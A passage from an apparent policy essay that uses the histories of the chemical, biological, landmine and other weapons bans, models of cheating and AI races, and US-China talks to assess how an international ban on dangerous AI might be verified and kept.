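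### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Tear gas can make a conventional attack much deadlier. Western intelligence agencies believe Russian forces use it to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches in order to shoot them, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

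Between November 2024 and June 2025 the OPCW published three reports on samples from the front line. The third, *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), concerns a drone that crashed near a Ukrainian observation post in February 2025 and two gas grenades that soldiers found there. Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in samples from the grenades and the soil. The OPCW team interviewed six people, checked the digital records, and concluded that Ukraine had properly preserved the evidence.

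This is strong evidence that someone used tear gas at the front, but weaker evidence about who did, because Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples and Ukraine had not asked the OPCW to assign blame. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the OPCW as explaining that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from".

In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, conducted with OPCW help, of a September 2024 attack. It was the first to link the use of CS tear gas to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The evidence includes a video, posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe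 blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). The European Union and 34 countries called for an immediate end to such attacks and for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

Ukraine counts about 14,000 cases of Russian chemical weapons use since 2022, of which about 3,000 led to medical treatment. The OPCW has tested samples from only a few of these cases, so the total relies on Ukraine's own reporting. In 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Russia denied it. Russia says that Ukraine used chloropicrin in January and April 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (Алешин, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*).

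### How well the ban has worked

The Convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared chemical weapons. Russia and the United States held about 95% of them, and both destroyed their stocks under international inspection despite years of poor relations. This also made it harder to return to chemical warfare on the scale of the 1980s, since a country would first have to rebuild its factories and arsenals. The main limit on this success is that Syria and probably Russia did not declare everything they had.

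The treaty's record in preventing use is mixed. Besides Syria and Britain, the OPCW lists confirmed use in Iraq, where the Islamic State group used mustard gas, and in Malaysia, where assassins used VX to kill the half-brother of North Korea's leader in 2017. Syria is the only one of the treaty's 193 members whose armed forces the OPCW has blamed for attacks, but most members had never wanted chemical weapons, so not all of their restraint is due to the treaty. Governments accused of using the weapons nearly always deny it, which suggests that they expect an admission to harm them.

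**Detecting breaches.** Inspectors are good at identifying a chemical after an attack but much worse at finding hidden weapons in a country that obstructs them. Members had declared about 5,400 industrial sites by 2013. At the OPCW's target of 241 routine inspections a year, visiting each site once would take about 22 years. Inspectors visit the riskiest plants more often, so others may wait longer.

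The treaty also has gaps that more visits would not close. Members do not have to accept regular inspections of their tear gas, so the OPCW cannot tell whether grenades held for the police have gone to an army. The OPCW's head warned in 2025 that new technology was making fentanyl and other dangerous opioids faster, easier and cheaper to produce. The organisation is also short of money. Members paid their contributions so late in 2025 that it used up its reserve, which covers about five weeks of work.

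The treaty has been weakest at punishing breaches. Syria did not lose its OPCW vote until eight years after it joined, and individual governments decided on the air strikes and expulsions of diplomats. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto any UN sanctions against itself or an ally, as Russia did for Syria. The OPCW can vote to suspend a member but cannot impose sanctions or arrest anyone. Courts may do more in the end, since investigators have preserved evidence for future trials and Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect, according to *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026).

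### Lessons for AI

Supporters of a ban on dangerous AI can point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which countries destroyed weapons they already had and let foreign inspectors watch. The Convention also survived cheating by a member, and almost every country still belongs to it. A treaty can therefore be worth having without perfect compliance, as long as the world can survive the breaches.

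That condition is a serious problem for a ban on superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think must not fail even once. By that standard, a treaty that eliminated 72,304 tonnes of weapons but missed a few dozen Syrian bombs and rockets would have failed. The chemical weapons ban is a more encouraging precedent for bans on lesser dangers, such as AI that helps with cyberattacks, where preventing most breaches would still prevent most of the harm.

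People who favour conditional limits can argue that the three schedules are a better model than a general prohibition. Countries kept their chemical industries, and controls are strictest for the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses. Regulators could likewise set light rules for most AI models and strict ones for those with dangerous capabilities. But tear gas shows the risk of exemptions. If AI developers could keep models with strong hacking skills for defensive work, inspectors would have to check how the developers used them, and the OPCW makes no such check for tear gas.

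Opponents of a ban can reply that Assad kept chemical weapons through a decade of unusually close inspection, and that a powerful ally protected him from sanctions. This problem would be harder to solve under an AI treaty, because the most likely violators include the United States and China, which would also control the council in the draft treaty.

A large data centre is much harder to hide than a bomb, which can sit in a shed for years. This weakens opponents' argument that inspectors would miss a large AI project just as they missed Syria's weapons, though the comparison becomes fairer as dangerous training needs fewer chips.

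An AI treaty also could not allow its members anything like the 16 extra years that the United States took to finish destroying its chemical weapons. Those weapons did not become more powerful while they awaited destruction, so the world could wait until 2023. But if training methods keep improving threefold a year, chips left unregistered for two years could do about nine times as much useful training as when the treaty began.

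## The biological weapons ban and its enforcement

Governments banned biological weapons two decades before chemical ones, in a treaty that provided for no inspectors. The treaty is the closest precedent for an AI ban that countries sign before anyone knows how to verify compliance. The Soviet Union, one of its main drafters, violated it on an enormous scale.

### Why countries accepted a ban they could not check

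In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

The United States also had military reasons. A six-month government review had found that biological weapons gave it no compelling advantage. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and an epidemic can spread to the side that started it. The United States could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Poorer enemies had more use for a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon was trying to persuade them that germs were not worth the effort. That message was misleading, because secret American trials had shown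 that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale.

Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, since talks that also covered chemical weapons had made little progress for years. A British minister told negotiators in July 1969 that verifying the treaty was "simply not possible" (Feakes, 2023, *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*). The minister argued that most germs used in weapons were also needed for medical research, and that a building the size of a large garage could produce enough for military use. Britain did want suspected attacks to be investigated, but the final text was weaker on this point. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the final stage of negotiation began in August 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts.

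Governments therefore accepted a ban they could not verify largely because they thought a country that cheated would gain little. That reasoning is much harder to apply to AI, which the US and Chinese governments both expect to bring great economic and military power.

### What the Convention forbids and what it lacks

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins without a peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to spread them. Members may not help anyone else obtain such weapons. They had nine months to destroy what they had or convert it to peaceful use.

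The Convention does not forbid research, and it allows members to develop defences such as vaccines. Both can require the same germs as a weapon, so an outsider who sees the work may not be able to tell whether it is legal.

The treaty took effect in March 1975 and now has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Each government is responsible for checking its own compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten council members abstained.

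Members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they extended the exchange to vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Many members send nothing, and nobody checks the reports the others send. A support unit in Geneva collects the reports and helps run meetings, but it has only a handful of staff, while the chemical weapons inspectorate employs hundreds.

### The Soviet programme

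The Soviet Union signed the Convention in April 1972. Within about two years its leaders had created Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. It did make some, but its main purpose was to develop biological weapons for the armed forces. Biopreparat, military laboratories and institutes under other ministries formed a programme that employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

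Some people in the Soviet biological weapons program may have thought they were only keeping up with the United States. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. Inspections of American sites might have changed their minds, though the Soviet government might have continued the program anyway.

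An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. An accident alone would not have proved a breach, because the Convention allows work on anthrax vaccines.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, was able to investigate on the spot only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team worked out the source in several steps:

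1. The security police had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept autopsy notes and tissue samples. These showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax, which contaminated meat would not explain.
2. The team interviewed survivors and victims' families to find out where each person had lived and worked, and marked the places on a map. Most lay in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city.
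3. Farther south, farm animals had died of anthrax in villages along the same line.
4. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along this line on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

Meselson and his colleagues concluded in *Science* in 1994 that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory into the air. The evidence is very strong, because the medical, geographical and weather records all point to the same place and day. But the study came 15 years after the accident. In the 1980s, when Meselson could rely only on what Soviet doctors told him, he had found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible. Outsiders could make the same mistake about an AI project if they relied on evidence chosen by the government that runs it.

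### The defectors and the failed inspections

Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years by then. Many of its employees knew only their own part of the work, and those who knew more had reason to fear the security police. AI companies have many potential whistleblowers too, but this record suggests that a determined government could keep them quiet long enough to defeat an AI treaty.

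The American and British governments raised Pasechnik's evidence with President Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly to avoid weakening him at home. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where they saw equipment that seemed far too large for vaccine research. Their hosts denied everything and obstructed the visit. Alibek joined the return visit to the United States that December and found that the old American weapons plants had been abandoned or converted. He moved to the United States in 1992 and described the Soviet programme in much more detail.

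President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another, starting with civilian sites and working out the rules for military ones later.

The civilian visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Because the agreement gave each side equal rights, Russian inspectors also visited American and British sites, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments then failed to agree on military sites, and the visits stopped. Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its main military biological laboratories. NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, writes in its overview only that the Soviet programme "supposedly" closed in 1992. The US government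 still accuses Russia of having a biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

Russia faced almost no penalty for the breach. The United States helped pay to dismantle a huge anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan. Paying for this was sensible because it removed the factory, but it gave future violators little reason to fear being caught.

### What it took to expose Iraq

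Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but had not ratified it when it began producing biological weapons in the 1980s. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council required it to give up these weapons and sent inspectors who could visit any site without warning. Economic sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq complied.

Even with these powers, inspectors took more than four years to uncover the programme. Iraq first denied that it had one, then admitted only to research. It claimed that its main factory, Al Hakam, made animal feed. Inspectors who visited the factory in 1991 were suspicious but could not prove what it was for.

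The breakthrough came when foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced germs for weapons, but still denied having put them into any. The next month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal, so it admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads and handed over a large collection of documents. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

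This is the best evidence that determined inspectors can expose a hidden biological programme. But these inspectors had powers that only a defeated country would accept, and the final admission still depended on a defector.

The inspectors also could not prove that nothing was left. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, but it had kept too few records to prove this. Kamel also told inspectors that the weapons had been destroyed, and he was right. Another defector, whom intelligence agencies called Curveball, invented a story about germ factories on trucks, and the United States used it to justify invading Iraq in 2003. An AI treaty that allows military action against suspected projects would also risk attacks based on false claims, especially if the evidence came from one person whom inspectors could not question.

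### The attempt to add inspections

The Soviet and Iraqi cases persuaded many members that the Convention needed a way to check compliance. In 1992 and 1993 a group of experts assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite pictures to interviews, and concluded that some of them would help. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to the Convention began in 1995.

By 2001 the draft had 23 articles and about 1,100 pairs of square brackets, which mark words that negotiators have not agreed on. That spring the chairman offered a compromise text. Feakes describes its three main parts:

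- Members would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories every year.
- Inspectors would visit some of these sites at random and could ask for unclear declarations to be explained.
- If a member suspected a breach, inspectors could investigate a suspected attack or a particular site, under the direction of a new organisation similar to the chemical weapons inspectorate.

In July 2001 the United States announced that it could not support the text of the protocol. American officials said that the protocol would not detect or deter cheating, that visits could expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defensive research, and that it might weaken controls on exports to suspect countries.

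The first objection was partly right, because random visits to declared laboratories would probably miss a small secret one. But Biopreparat and Al Hakam were large sites with false civilian purposes, and regular visits would have forced both governments to keep explaining equipment that did not fit those purposes. The draft would also have allowed investigations of suspect sites that a member had not declared.

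The second objection was stronger for biology than for chemistry. An inspector who takes a sample at a chemical plant usually learns little about how to run the plant. But a drug company's most valuable product may be a living microbe, which someone could copy from a single sample. AI companies have the same problem with a model's parameters.

Defensive research was also sensitive because a foreign inspector might find it hard to tell from a weapons project. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see how easily someone else could do it. The factory made only harmless bacteria, and American officials considered the work defensive and legal.

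Other countries had also made the negotiations difficult. Russia wanted the protocol to set threshold quantities of germs, which Western governments feared would make smaller amounts seem legal, and several developing countries wanted to end Western export controls. But the American refusal was decisive because the negotiators worked by consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) points out that under different rules the others could have continued without the United States, as several delegates wanted to do. Attempts to restart the talks, including one in 2011, failed, according to *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol* (Mathews, 2022).

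### President Trump's proposal and the current talks

In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention and put verification back on the agenda for the first time in two decades. American policy seemed to change in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by creating "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, saw the proposal as a political opening.

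The government has published little to support it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes the main follow-up, a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end and did not explain how AI would help with it. The United States submitted no working paper.

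AI could still help inspectors by quickly searching trade records like those that exposed Iraq's biological weapons program. A system that compared a country's imports, publications and building work with its declarations might show them where to look. But it could not get them into Russia's military laboratories, which are closed because the Russian government refuses entry. Governments would also have to trust the software, and Russia would hardly accept an accusation based on an American AI system's analysis if it could not examine how the system worked.

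The working group failed to finish its report in December 2025, when delegates had agreed on only about half of the text. That month Russia also blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of members. By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But agreement on separate paragraphs has no effect if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

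The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, and that in August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification. Members also still disagree about export controls, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). On verification, the draft would mainly create another working group to discuss possible measures, more than 50 years after the Convention took effect. Even full agreement on the draft would not produce inspections.

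This history supports the claim in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) that calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". It is weaker evidence against an agreement between a few countries, which would not need the consent of 189 countries. It is also a reason to settle verification before signing an AI treaty, because a member that benefits from the lack of inspections can block them afterwards.

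### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what a private group could do with money, scientists and several years without police attention. It had thousands of followers, some with advanced scientific training, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted.

From 1990 the cult tried several times to spread disease or biological poison in and around Tokyo. It is not known to have killed anyone this way. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings, and neighbours complained about the smell, but the strain was harmless.

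The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. It had built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but the factory never worked properly, and the sarin used on the subway was an impure batch that members had made in a hurry.

Neither treaty did much to stop the cult. Japan had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1982, but the Convention relies on each government to police its own territory, and the Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. The chemical weapons ban had not yet taken effect, and Japan passed a law specifically against making sarin only after the subway attack.

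The cult's members could read scientific papers but lacked the practical experience to notice and correct their mistakes, which had much to do with their failures with germs. A capable AI model might help novices find and fix such mistakes, which is why OpenAI's framework treats meaningful help to a novice as a threshold. A model could not do the laboratory work for them, and one historical case cannot show how much advice would have changed the result. Still, the case suggests that the scarcity of expertise has protected the public at least as much as the law has, so a model that made expertise easy to obtain would remove a protection that the Convention cannot replace.

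### A hidden laboratory or a large plant?

The hardest case is still the large garage that the British minister described. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, warned in the 1990s that countries could make biological weapons cheaply in fairly modest facilities and use them secretly. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI took almost seven years to conclude that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, who killed himself before he could be tried.

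Training a frontier model is more like running Stepnogorsk or Al Hakam. A foreign government has a fair chance of finding the site but would have difficulty learning what goes on inside. Iraq claimed that Al Hakam made animal feed, and inspectors who visited in 1991 could not prove what it was for. Biopreparat claimed to make medicines. A data centre's operator could similarly claim to be running a permitted service while training a forbidden model.

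A ban on AI development is easiest to enforce before training is complete, because anyone who has a finished model's parameters can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than training it required. Biological weapons programmes had a similar turning point, since a scientist could carry away in a small tube what an institute had taken years to develop.

### What the Soviet breach did to the ban

The Soviet case shows that a great power's signature is poor evidence that it will comply. The Soviet Union helped write the rules, faced no inspections, and expanded its programme while its main rival gave up its own.

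However, the ban survived the Soviet breach. The United States did not restart its weapons programme when it learned of the breach, and no other country is known to have used it to justify openly leaving the Convention. CBW Events argues that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people had feared, and gives the Convention a large part of the credit. It is hard to say how much the Convention contributed, because the weapons' military drawbacks would have put off many governments even without a treaty.

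The norm also made the Soviet weapons less useful. A government can't openly threaten an enemy with an arsenal it denies having, so the programme did little to deter anyone. Secrecy would hinder an AI project much less, because a forbidden model could do research, break into computers or help design its successor without its owner admitting that it existed.

The United States could tolerate two decades of Soviet cheating because it did not need biological weapons to defend itself. Its nuclear weapons deterred a Soviet attack of any kind. A country that kept a ban on superintelligence while its rival secretly broke it might have no such protection, and its leaders would know this when they decided whether to sign.

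The conditions of 1969 are more likely to hold for narrower bans on AI. A government gains little from letting companies publish models that help amateurs make biological weapons, since those amateurs might attack its own citizens. It could give up such models, as Nixon gave up biological weapons, without first making sure that every rival had done the same.

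## Would rival states and companies hold back?

President Nixon could give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union because he expected to lose little if the Soviets cheated. A government or company that gave up dangerous AI might lose far more to a cheating rival, and would itself be more tempted to cheat.

### When cheating pays

Suppose one party to a ban is thinking of building the forbidden system in secret. Its decision depends on four quantities:

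- *p*, the chance that others catch it in time to stop the project;
- *G*, the gain from a secret lead;
- *D*, the harm it expects to suffer from its own system, for example by losing control of it;
- *L*, the penalty if others catch it.

Cheating pays if

(1 − *p*)(*G* − *D*) − *pL* > 0.

Only the proportions matter, so take a gain of 100 and a penalty of 50.

| Chance of being caught (*p*) | Expected harm from own system (*D*) | Value of cheating |
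|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 60 | −5 |

Cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught reaches

(*G* − *D*) ÷ (*G* − *D* + *L*).

Inspectors need a 67% chance of catching a cheater to deter it if it expects no harm from its system, but only 44% if it expects a harm of 60. The more harm a cheater expects, the less inspection is needed, and a leader who expected more harm than gain would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

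Penalties matter as much as inspectors. If the penalty, *L*, is zero and the gain exceeds the harm, a state benefits from cheating unless detection is certain. The Soviet Union faced almost no penalty for Biopreparat, and Russia's veto protected Syria from UN sanctions, so a powerful government could reasonably expect a small penalty for breaking an AI treaty. A huge gain also makes cheating harder to deter. If superintelligence were worth 1,000 instead of 100, with no expected harm and the same penalty of 50, inspectors would need a 95% chance of catching the cheater.

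Companies are easier to deter than states because a government can set the penalty. Suppose a company with revenue of $500 million a year could earn an extra $50 million by breaking a national ban, but would lose that gain if caught. If the penalty were $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, inspectors would need a 98% chance of catching the company to deter it. A fine of 7% of revenue, the European maximum, would reduce that to 59%, and losing a whole year's revenue would reduce it to 9%. The government could also inspect all the company's domestic rivals, which would address the complaint in "Pacing the Frontier" that no laboratory can slow down alone.

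A US president who ordered AI companies to stop would risk a stock market crash as well as a Chinese lead in AI. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of US wealth is in the same shares.

### Why shared danger is not enough

*D* should include only the harm that cheating adds. Suppose a government expects a harm of 60 from its own system but thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will cause the same disaster anyway. Cheating then adds only 30 to the expected harm, and at *p* = 0.5 the value of cheating rises from −5 to +10. Fear of AI therefore restrains a government only if it believes that holding back makes disaster less likely.

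In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. If the winner has taken care *s*, the chance of a disaster is 1 − *s*, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

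The teams also differ from real partners in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity, *e*. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader takes care

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*,

or complete care if the result is above 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

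When enmity is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a level of care of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader takes every precaution. Teams in the model race unless enmity is low or the leader is far ahead, even though they all understand the danger perfectly.

By some measures, the American lead is small. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford report's finding that in March 2026 the best American AI system was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Users' preferences are a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, but if the gap in those capabilities is similar, the model predicts little caution on either side.

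Armstrong and his co-authors also found that disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in precautions could win the race. This is a reason for caution about talks in which countries compare their AI systems' abilities without agreeing to limit them. It is not an argument against inspecting a halt, because the model includes no option to stop and no agreement to enforce.

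When both sides expect more harm than gain from building these systems, neither wants to cheat on a ban, but each may race because it fears that the other is racing. The inspectors' main job is then to reassure both sides. This is easier than catching a determined cheater, because an honest government has reason to help the inspectors.

### Why some weapons bans last

Governments have obeyed some weapons bans for decades, and scholars disagree about why. The simplest explanation is that the weapons were not very useful, but Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that this cannot fully explain the ban on poison gas, because armies have kept many weapons of doubtful value.

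Price traces the stigma against gas weapons partly to a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899, before any army had a practical gas shell. It banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and its defenders argued that this did not break the declaration because nobody had fired a projectile. The ban failed, but it had already marked gas as a special kind of weapon, and governments that used gas afterwards had to justify themselves. An early ban on dangerous AI might also be useful even if someone broke it, as long as the first breach was not catastrophic.

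The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War, although neither North Vietnam nor Iraq had any to fire back. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald concludes that American leaders held back partly because they believed using nuclear weapons would be abhorrent and expected others to think so too.

However, this taboo covers using nuclear weapons, not possessing them, and nine countries now have them. It may also be weaker than it looks. In an experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, more than half of the Americans surveyed approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

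Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth applied the history of arms control to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argue that countries accept limits on a weapon when it seems more horrible than useful, and can keep to them when the limits are clear, compliance can be checked, and few countries need to agree. They think a ban on all military AI is unlikely to work, but narrower limits might.

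These accounts suggest four conditions that help a ban to last. The table applies them to superintelligence and to a narrower danger.

| Condition | Superintelligence | Models that help amateurs make biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Poor: governments expect great power from advanced AI | Good: the amateurs might attack anyone |
| Clear line | Poor: there is no example to test a definition against | Fair: tests can show the ability, but not its absence |
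| Few suppliers | Good for new chips, poor for training methods | Fair now, poor once anyone can download such a model |
| Public revulsion | Fair: many people are afraid, but they like and use today's AI | Good: people already regard germ weapons with horror |

Of the conditions that help a ban hold, superintelligence meets only one well, which is that few companies supply the chips. That will matter less as training needs fewer chips. Public fear could grow quickly after a disaster, as revulsion at poison gas did after the First World War. A ban on superintelligence can't rely on that, because the ban's supporters fear that the first disaster would leave no chance to respond.

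Military usefulness is the hardest of the four conditions to change. An AI system that could defeat a rival's army would be worth more than almost any weapon governments have given up. Governments would give it up only if they believed that nobody could control it, and so it would be of little military use to anyone. The belief that AI is dangerous therefore affects two of the conditions, usefulness and revulsion.

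### Lasers, clones and mirror bacteria

Governments and scientists have sometimes stopped a technology before it spread.

**Blinding lasers.** In the early 1990s, the United States and China were developing portable lasers that could permanently damage soldiers' eyes. By 1995, a Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs. That October, governments agreed on a protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The Pentagon cancelled one of its laser programmes at about the same time. No army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

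Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers, because they already had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier and kept lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily. The protocol does not mention development, so it is a precedent for stopping a weapon from spreading rather than for preventing its development.

**Human cloning.** The birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, announced in 1997, suggested that scientists might soon clone a person. Many countries made this illegal, and nobody is known to have done it, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Governments failed to agree on a treaty because, while nearly all opposed cloning babies, some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. The UN adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. A treaty limited to cloned babies might have succeeded,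 and an AI ban broad enough to forbid useful research could fail for the same reason.

Cloning was also unattractive. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and people who want children have safer ways to have them. A similar norm against editing the genes of future children did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of edited twins in 2018. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The punishment may have discouraged imitators, but it came after the twins were born, which would be too late under a ban that must never fail.

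**Mirror life.** Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life normally uses only one. Scientists might one day build a "mirror" bacterium from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They said nobody should create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. They thought making one would take at least another ten years.

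The closest parallel to a ban on superintelligence is the call by scientists to halt work on creating mirror life. They asked for the halt before anyone could create mirror organisms, and some of them had been working towards that goal themselves. They also drew a clear line that leaves researchers free to make mirror molecules for medicines.

In the formula, *D* is very large for mirror bacteria, because an outbreak would also threaten whoever released them, and *G* is small, because few people would profit from making them. Blinding lasers and cloning also offered small gains. All three cases show that people can give up a technology in advance, but they don't show whether people would do so when the winner of a race might dominate the world.

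### The landmine withdrawals

The treaty against anti-personnel landmines met two of the conditions well. It was clear what the treaty banned, and pictures of injured children had made the weapons repellent to many people. It took effect in 1999, and more than 160 countries joined, though not Russia, China or the United States.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made mines more valuable to Russia's neighbours. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the mine ban treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was using on a huge scale. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not allow a country to leave during a war.

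These countries gave notice and left openly, so better inspections would not have kept them in. Their case shows that a ban can weaken when a member's enemy stays outside and the danger from that enemy grows. An AI treaty without China or the United States would have this problem from the start. Even if both joined, either might leave if relations got worse. It could then use its existing data centres immediately, whereas Finland had to obtain new mines.

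Most members stayed in the landmine treaty, including many with no dangerous neighbour. A similar record would offer little reassurance under an AI ban, because the countries with the most reason to leave are also the most able to build the banned systems.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's account, the talks stalled after President Trump returned to office in 2025.

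Trump and Xi revived them in 2026, when they met three times.

In Beijing in May, the two leaders agreed to resume government talks on AI. Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim more narrowly, as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. This fits the formula, since neither government gains from arming such groups. Bessent also said the United States could hold these talks because it was ahead.

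Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks shortly before the September summit in Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries' leaders then announced a regular dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents.

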